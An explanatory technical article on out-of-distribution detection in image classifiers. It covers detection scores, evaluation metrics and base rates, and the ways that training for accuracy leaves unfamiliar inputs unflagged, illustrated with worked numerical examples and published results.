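# Training models to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and why training for accuracy alone is not enough

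## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a trained model that come from a different distribution than its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. If the only labels are cat and dog and someone submits a photograph of an airplane, the network must return one of them, even though both are wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the picture contains features that happen to separate cats from dogs.

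An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and should flag the airplane but not the cats and dogs. What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of a food classifier that rejects a selfie and a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver when it encounters an object that wasn't in its training data.

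The modern line of work began with a paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017. They found that the largest probability a classifier outputs tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs in image, text and speech tasks. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, the paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". The idea of letting a classifier decline a case is older, and Yang and colleagues trace it to early work on abstention with much simpler models. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a baseline method that needs little computation, and test tasks assembled from existing datasets.

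### From an image to a label

A classifier works in two stages, which Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, call the feature extractor and the classification head. The feature extractor is almost the whole network. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the image's features. In a small network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used for some of their experiments, there are 512 of them. The head then computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

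$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one over the $K$ classes:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, assigns a picture the logits (6, 1, 1). Their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 2.7, which sum to about 408.9. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives a probability of about 0.987 for cat and a little under 0.007 for each of the other two.

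Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the training data. For one example with correct label $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the picture above shows a cat, its loss is 0.013; if it shows a dog, its loss is 5.01. The loss is therefore close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. Accuracy is the share of test inputs whose most probable class is the correct one. It is a coarser measure, because a correct class with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.987. Training uses the loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, but people usually quote accuracy for the finished classifier.

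Both quantities are defined only for inputs whose correct label is on the list. The airplane has no such label, so it enters neither average. Since the probabilities must sum to one whatever the input, the larger of two can never be below 0.5, and the largest of $K$ can never be below $1/K$. This kind of classifier therefore cannot answer "none of these", and the closest it can come is to spread its probability evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that this rarely happens because the exponential function grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes a very large lead in probability. In the example, a lead of five makes cat 148 times as probable as dog. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%.

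### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD inputs come from another. How different the other one must be is a question that researchers long left open. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, remark that they could find no formal definition even in the founding papers, and they supply one. It concerns distributions over pairs of an input and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every share $\delta$ below 100%, there is a region $R$ of such pairs for which

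$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } \epsilon > 0$$

Almost everything the new distribution produces is outside what the ID distribution can produce. For example, a picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the pair of that picture and the label "car" has zero probability under the dataset's distribution.

Real image collections do not meet this condition unless somebody cleans them. When building their tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one supposedly OOD dataset and 1,305 from another because the images overlapped with the ID classes. An uncleaned test would count it as a miss when a detector correctly accepts such an image.

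A distribution can change in its classes or in its appearance. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, so no available label is correct, as with the airplane. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when blurring a photograph of a dog or replacing it with a cartoon dog. Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues insist that a blurry dog still counts as in-distribution, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark it as unknown.

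Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, or with an agent designed to play only one game, it can be sensible to reject everything that departs from the training conditions, including familiar classes that look different from the training examples. To cover such cases, they propose a broader definition, in which a detector should catch inputs that the model cannot generalise to or is not meant to generalise to. What counts as OOD then depends partly on the model's purpose and cannot be determined from the data alone. Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by using OOD inputs from classes the model never trained on.

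Such inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and images of handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenery as far-OOD. The far-OOD images differ from the training data in both subject and low-level statistics, such as those of colour and texture, so a detector has more differences to use.

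ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that the same judgement becomes hard to make, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect by construction for ImageNet, whereas for CIFAR-10 this is a finding.

Several related problems have similar names. OOD generalisation aims to label shifted inputs correctly, such as recognising a blurry dog as a dog, whereas OOD detection aims to withhold a prediction on inputs that have no correct label. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and looks for deviations from it, which Li and colleagues note may include rare examples from the training distribution. Open-set recognition is practically the same task as OOD detection, but its researchers usually create tests by splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, and they discourage the use of extra training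 data.

### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every detector has the same outer form. It computes a single number $S(x)$ for the input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so that a high score means "familiar". Some papers reverse the sign, which changes nothing of substance.

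Engineers usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ without OOD data, which is convenient because they can't collect unforeseen inputs in advance. For example, they might run the network on 1,000 held-out ID images and set $\lambda$ so that the 50 lowest scores fall below it. The detector will then accept about 95% of ID inputs, as long as the distribution of ID data doesn't change. This fixes the false alarm rate on ID inputs at about 5%, but it doesn't show how many OOD inputs the detector will accept.

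The scores can come from the logits or the features. The four that follow are all post-hoc in their basic form, meaning that they use an already trained network without changing its weights.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the score that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

It costs nothing extra, since the classifier computes it anyway. Its weakness is that it depends only on the differences between the logits and ignores their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level, the energy:

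$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Energy is low for inputs that the model treats as familiar, so the detection score is $-E(x)$.

The picture with logits (6, 1, 1) and another with logits (2, −3, −3) have identical softmax probabilities, because in both the first logit exceeds each of the others by five. The MSP is about 0.987 for both, so no threshold on it can separate them. However, the exponentials of the logits sum to 408.9 for the first picture and 7.49 for the second, which gives energies of about −6.01 and −2.01. An energy threshold between those values accepts the first picture and flags the second.

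Something close to this occurs with real images. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number that went through the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores stand in a simple relation:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than unfamiliar ones. These differences partly cancel in the sum, so Liu and colleagues argue for using the energy by itself.

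The same arithmetic shows a limit of the energy score. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities or its cross-entropy loss, so the loss does not require training inputs to have low energy. Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that training still lowers their energy by raising the logit of the correct class. The score relies on a gap in energy between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This gap is a by-product of how training usually goes, so its size has to be measured for a given network and kind of unfamiliar input.

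Two other widely used scores leave the logits aside and ask how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, give a reason for this. A softmax probability can be high for any input that lies far from the boundary between the classes, even one that lies nowhere near the training data. Their own score is the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. It requires the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, which records how the features vary around those means:

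$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 0.25 and 4. An input two units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, while an input two units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is an ordinary value.

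The formula fits best if the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by observing that such clouds would produce probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a classifier with softmax probabilities may well have features of some other shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on the features of a trained network and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

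They therefore dropped the assumption and used the distance to the nearest training examples. Their method first scales each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and stores the vectors of the whole training set. For a new input with vector $z^*$, it sorts the stored vectors by their distance from $z^*$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

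Sun and colleagues set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10, which is large enough that a few odd training images cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar. The method depends on scaling the features, and they report that nearest-neighbour distances on the raw features of an ordinary classifier work poorly. The detector also needs more memory than the Mahalanobis score, because it stores a feature vector for each training image it compares against, rather than only the means and one matrix.

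These names refer to families of methods more than to fixed procedures. Lee and colleagues, for instance, also change each input slightly before scoring it and combine distances from several layers of the network. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, these two additions raised the share of OOD inputs detected from 55% to 96%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Other post-hoc detectors alter the features before computing a score. According to Krumpl and colleagues, ReAct clips abnormally large activations, and ASH prunes activations and rescales those that remain. Other methods change the training itself, for example by showing the network a collection of outliers.

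### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags an input is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two other metrics.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input ranks as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, and many papers report the figure as a percentage. Suppose that three ID inputs have scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves through all its possible values, and the area under it equals the ranking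 probability.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores make no sense as probabilities. For example, the digit classifier that was on average 91% confident about random noise gave most real digits still higher probabilities, so Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 90% for the MSP on that task. A user who took the 91% as the probability that a prediction on noise was correct would be badly misled, but a well-chosen threshold would detect much of the noise.

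FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold $\lambda$ where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. A positive is an input that the detector classifies as in-distribution, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) already used FPR95 for its main result, a fall from 34.7% to 4.3%.

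Not all papers follow this convention. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so they use the same abbreviation for the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two quantities can differ widely for the same detector, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition. The AUROC does not have this problem, because it stays the same when one swaps the roles of ID and OOD and also reverses the sign of the score.

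AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of textures. The MSP had the higher AUROC, 88.5% against 85.2% for the energy score, but the energy score had the better FPR95, 52.8% against 59.3%. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, which may not suit a given application.

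Either figure depends on the pair of datasets as well as the detector. Using one CIFAR-10 network throughout, Sun and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 9% when the OOD inputs were house numbers and 84% when they were photographs of places. To address this, researchers often average results over several test sets, but the average is of little use unless the inputs that turn up in practice resemble that mixture.

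### How often an alarm is right

A detector's operator wants to know how many of its alarms are worth attending to. AUROC and FPR95 don't measure this, because both treat ID and OOD inputs as separate groups, regardless of how common each group is.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and that a detector with an FPR95 of 40% uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It accepts 40 of the OOD inputs and flags the other 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. So only 60 of the 555 flagged inputs, or about 11%, are OOD.

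In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs in the stream, the share of correct alarms at this threshold is

$$\frac{\pi \,(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi \,(1-\text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

With the same detector and the same threshold, the answer depends heavily on $\pi$:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
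| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

In the original example, a better detector would still leave most alarms false, because the threshold rejects one ID input in twenty. Even if the FPR95 were zero, so that all 100 OOD inputs set off an alarm, there would still be 495 false alarms, and only 17% of alarms would be correct.

An operator usually does not know the share $\pi$. Krumpl and colleagues describe the inputs to a deployed model as a mixture of ID and OOD in unknown proportions. Test sets often contain a far larger share of OOD inputs than a working system would receive. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using as many OOD as ID inputs, which they call inflated for real-world settings. The detector in the table would look excellent on such a test, because 92% of its alarms would be correct.

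Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). When OOD inputs are the class to find, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The AUPR summarises how high precision stays as recall rises.

Their results show why the addition was useful. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as OOD inputs, the MSP reached an AUROC of 95% and an AUPR of 97%. With a film-review classifier and product reviews as OOD inputs, the AUROC was again 95%, but the AUPR was 60%. About two thirds of the inputs in the first test were OOD, compared with about a ninth in the second. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the proportions may not explain the whole gap, but the AUPR was lower where OOD inputs were rarer,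 as the formula predicts. An operator still needs to know $\pi$, because the AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set and would be different at another proportion.

A detector can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. In the example with 100 OOD inputs, the detector accepts 9,445 inputs, of which 40 are OOD, so it reduces the share of OOD inputs reaching the classifier's users from 1% to 0.4%. Whether that reduction justifies 555 interruptions depends on how disruptive each one is and how much harm a missed OOD input can do. An operator who wants fewer interruptions can lower the threshold so that 99% of ID inputs pass, which cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99. The detector will then miss some of the 60 OOD inputs it used to catch, and the FPR95 doesn't show how many.

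## Why training for accuracy leaves unseen inputs unhandled

An ordinary classifier tends to give unfamiliar inputs smaller logits or unusual features. The detection scores above rely on that tendency, but the training procedure does not require it. Several mechanisms weaken it, and some instead cause high confidence on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The last mechanism below causes wrong labels on familiar classes, which a detector cannot correct.

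### The objective covers only the training distribution

The training loss and accuracy are both averages over in-distribution (ID) examples, so neither depends on how a classifier handles an out-of-distribution input such as an airplane. If two classifiers compute the same probabilities on every ID input, they have the same loss and accuracy, even if they assign different probabilities to airplanes.

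Suppose two classifiers of cats, dogs and horses each label 95% of 1,000 test images correctly. Given a photograph of an airplane, the first assigns a probability of 0.987 to cat, and the second assigns 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to the three classes. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would flag the airplane for the second classifier but not for the first. Testing them on more images of cats, dogs and horses would not reveal this difference.

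Training changes what the network computes for an airplane, because the same weights process every input, but this change is a side effect of fitting the animals and depends on factors such as the architecture and the random starting weights. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models on one task so that they perform about equally well on ID data but behave differently on shifted data. The more such models one can train, the further the data are from determining a single solution, and the paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks allow more than one. It also warns that a model may do well on shifted data by accident. The paper is mainly about labelling shifted inputs correctly, but the loss constrains a model's confidence on unseen classes no better than it constrains those labels.

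High accuracy does not guarantee good behavior on unseen inputs because the training objective does not constrain how a classifier responds to them. This missing constraint does not explain why classifiers are so often confident on such inputs, since it would equally allow cautious responses. Accuracy and detection may still improve together in practice, but whether they do has to be measured.

Accuracy also gives no credit for abstaining. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and on each of the other 100 its best guess has a 40% chance of being right. If it abstains on those 100, its accuracy is 90%. If it guesses, it will get about 40 of them right on average, for an accuracy of about 94%. For an image of an airplane, which belongs to none of the classifier's classes, every available label is wrong, so guessing and abstaining both score zero. Choosing a model by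 accuracy therefore favours guessing on difficult ID inputs and gives no reason to abstain on OOD ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a general version of this for tests that award one point for an acceptable answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". Let $g(r)$ be the score that the grader gives to answer $r$, and suppose there are finitely many possible answers. The answerer may be unsure which of them the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one answer that is not an abstention. The chances of acceptance over these answers therefore satisfy

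$$\sum_r \Pr[g(r)=1] \ge 1$$

Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so if an input has an acceptable answer, guessing an answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blurred cat has an acceptable answer, but an airplane doesn't if the classifier has no label for it. Abstaining can have the higher expected score if the test penalises errors more than abstentions.

### Features that separate only the known classes

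An unseen class would still be detectable if the network's features recorded what makes it unusual. But training shapes the features only through their effect on the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. With three classes and 512 features, there are two independent differences, such as cat minus dog and cat minus horse. At any moment in training, a feature vector can therefore move in 510 independent directions without changing the loss. Information about an unseen class may survive in those directions, but the loss does nothing to create or preserve it.

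Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It reached 95% accuracy. But when they showed it dogs and plotted the features of all four classes in two dimensions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

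Dogs share almost every feature that distinguishes a cat from an airplane or a truck, such as fur or a face, so training did not require the network to learn the finer differences between cats and dogs. The same kind of network learns those differences when both animals are among its classes, so the problem comes from the training task. Changing the score would not help much, because the logits are computed from the same features and overlap wherever the features do.

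Li and colleagues chose these classes to illustrate the problem, and dogs are near-OOD for a network trained to recognize cats. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers can miss even plainly different inputs when all their training images come from one narrow domain. Classifiers trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% when the OOD inputs were handwritten digits.

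Their explanation is that a property common to all training images cannot help to choose between the labels. The fact that a picture is an X-ray is useful for recognising that a digit does not belong, but useless for telling one disease from another. They prove that the domain information disappears completely from a representation $z$ that keeps everything needed for the label $y$ and minimises

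$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the weight on predicting the label relative to compressing the input. The theorem applies to this idealised objective, whereas cross-entropy has no explicit compression term. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that real networks may compress only partly. Given their FPR95 of 53%, the features must still have carried some of the difference between digits and scans, because a score with no information about whether an input is ID or OOD has an FPR95 of 95%.

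Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured this compression using the effective rank of the features, which equals $n$ if the variation is spread evenly over $n$ directions and is zero in the rest. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features per image, but on six of eight single-domain datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples, their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. It was about 62 times the number of classes on photographs of rocks and about 13 times on photographs of rubbish, where images within a class vary a great deal.

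Starting from better features did not prevent the loss. Further training DINOv2, a network that had learned from varied images without labels, on a single domain lowered its effective rank and tended to raise the FPR95. This suggests that the training objective is the cause. Still, in 28 of 30 trials on the six compressed datasets, OOD inputs had more energy outside the main class directions than ID inputs did. This remaining signal is weak, and standard scores give it little weight, but the paper does not rule out that another score could recover it.

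In the 2025 paper, skipping fine-tuning on labels made inputs from other domains much easier to detect, but unseen classes within the same domain somewhat harder. A ResNet fine-tuned on single-domain data had an FPR95 of 38.9% for inputs from other domains and 61.8% for unseen classes within the domain. Nearest-neighbour distances on the features of a pretrained network without this fine-tuning gave 0.9% and 79.7%, respectively.

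### Logits that keep growing

Missing features can make an unseen input look like a known class, but they do not explain why the classifier would assign that class a probability as high as 0.99. One reason for the high probability is that cross-entropy can keep falling after the classifier labels every training example correctly.

Take one training example with correct label $y$, and let $m_j = f_y - f_j$ be the lead of the correct logit over that of class $j$. Multiplying all the logits by a constant $c > 0$ gives the loss

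$$\ell(c) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-c\,m_j}\Big)$$

and its derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dc} = -\,\frac{\sum_{j \ne y} m_j\, e^{-c\,m_j}}{1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-c\,m_j}}$$

If the example is correctly classified, every lead $m_j$ is positive, so the derivative is negative for every $c$. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow but never reaches it. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

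For the cat picture with logits (6, 1, 1), the loss is about 0.0134. Doubling the logits to (12, 2, 2) reduces it to about 0.00009. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states that if a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by any constant above 1 strictly lowers the average loss. So no finite logits minimize the loss in that case. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) credits Soudry and colleagues with finding that gradient descent drives the logits towards infinity on such data.

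Mistakes have the opposite effect. If the picture with logits (6, 1, 1) actually shows a dog, doubling the logits raises its loss from about 5 to about 10. That increase outweighs the combined reduction in loss on about 375 equally confident correct examples. Training therefore pushes most strongly towards larger logits once few or no training errors remain.

The growth of logits during training also affects inputs outside the training data, because the network processes them with the same weights. Suppose an unfamiliar picture has logits (2, 1, 0), which give a top probability of 0.67. If further training triples the logits to (6, 3, 0), the top probability rises to 0.95, although the network has learned nothing about the picture. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) tracked the length of the logit vector during training and found that it increased for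 both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. Logit normalization, the remedy it proposes, removes that length from the loss.

In practice the logits stay finite, since engineers stop training after a limited time and usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Growth in the logits also does less damage to detection than to the probabilities themselves. With two classes whose logits differ by $d$, the MSP is

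$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c|d|}}$$

For any positive $c$, it increases with $|d|$, so multiplying every logit by the same $c$ changes neither the order of the inputs nor the AUROC. With more than two classes, the order can change, and real training does not scale the logits of all inputs equally.

Very large logits also cause rounding errors. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, the computed top probability is exactly 1 once one logit exceeds the other by about 17, so the MSP can no longer rank inputs whose logits differ by more than that. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes networks whose logits grew so large during training that such rounding errors stopped them from improving. Computing the softmax with 64 bits delayed the problem but did not remove it.

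### Confidence far from the data

The architecture can produce high confidence even if the logits on the training data are moderate. Most image networks of the kind discussed here use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$$

A network made of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region $l$, the network's logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class.

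Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what this implies for distant inputs. Suppose that in no region does $V^l$ have two identical rows. Then for almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, this probability approaches 1. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units, provided the output layer is linear.

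In the proof, the input $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the largest rate and the others grows without limit. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

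The condition that no two rows are identical prevents two classes from having the same rate everywhere in a region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows give the same rate.

A classifier with one input number and two logits, $x$ and $-x$, shows the effect. The probability of the first class is

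$$p(1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The classifier's confidence is 0.881 at $x = 1$ and about 0.999999998 at $x = 10$. If all the training data were between −2 and 2, the classifier would be far more confident about the input at 10 than about most of its training examples.

The energy score fails in the same way. In this example, $-E(x)$ is about 1.13 at $x=1$ and 10 at $x=10$, so the distant input appears more familiar. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the problem to more distant inputs. With a divisor of 10, the confidence at $x=10$ drops to 0.881, but at $x=100$ it is again almost exactly 1. A distance-based score can avoid the error if the distant input's features are also far from those of the training data. With $x$ itself as the feature, the Mahalanobis distance would flag the input at 10.

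A network that uses softmax and cross-entropy can avoid this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues conclude that the fault is inherent in the ReLU architecture.

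The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. After the inputs were projected back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them.

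For less contrived inputs the picture is more mixed. The following results are for their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with the MSP as the detection score:

| Input | Average top probability | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (ID) | 0.949 | – | – |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
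| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 100% |

Ordinary OOD images received lower probabilities on average than ID images, but the two groups overlapped so much that the detector accepted more than 70% of the OOD images. For the last row, Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meaningless images within the valid range can therefore also receive completely confident predictions, although average confidence on noise images is lower without this search.

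*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a tendency in the opposite direction. As inputs move further from the training distribution, predictions often approach a constant, which is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, this is easy to work out. If a share $\pi_c$ of the training examples belongs to class $c$, a fixed prediction $q$ has an average loss of

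$$-\sum_c \pi_c \log q_c$$

which is smallest when $q_c = \pi_c$. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, each class would get a probability of 0.1, and an MSP threshold would easily flag the input.

The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, whereas an unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the same range as any other. The table is consistent with predictions becoming partly more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Images of house numbers lowered the average top probability from 0.949 to 0.800, still far above 0.1. The ReLU theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that confidence cannot guarantee detection than as an explanation of why detectors miss a typical OOD photograph.

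### Shortcuts that fail after a shift

The mechanisms so far concern inputs with no correct label on the list, but training for accuracy can also lead a network to mislabel classes it was trained on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a thought experiment. If most training photographs of cows show green pastures and most of camels show deserts, a network can achieve a low training error by classifying the background, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

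They measured the effect with Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 label 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. A rule that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured images with label 1 red and images with label 0 green, with exceptions for 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment, the exceptions make up 90% of images, which reverses the association between colour and label.

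A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average if they are equally large. On the test environment it is right 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the combined training data and reported averages over ten runs:

| Classifier | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
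|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mostly on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 17.1%, well below the 50% of random guessing. Relying on colour gave the best accuracy in the training environments, because colour is correct more often than shape when the two disagree there. A network that ignored colour would have scored about ten points lower on new images from those environments. The 87.4% is slightly higher than colour and shape together allow on such images, which suggests that the network also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. When the network was trained on grey images, it could not use colour, and its accuracy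 hardly fell.

The designers of this test knew in advance which feature would stop predicting the label. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to work without that knowledge, by looking for features whose relation to the label is the same in both training environments. It did much better than ordinary training on this test, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method fails on some variants of the task, most clearly when colour is the reliable feature and shape is not.

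This is a failure of generalisation, and OOD detection does not repair it. The test images show the same ten digits as before, with the same two possible labels, so the right response is a correct label. A detector that looks at single images could not give a dependable warning either, because the network has seen many examples of every combination of colour and shape. Only the proportions of these combinations and their relation to the labels have changed. The published probabilities imply that colour and shape point to different labels in 30% to 35% of images in the training environments and 70% in the test environment.

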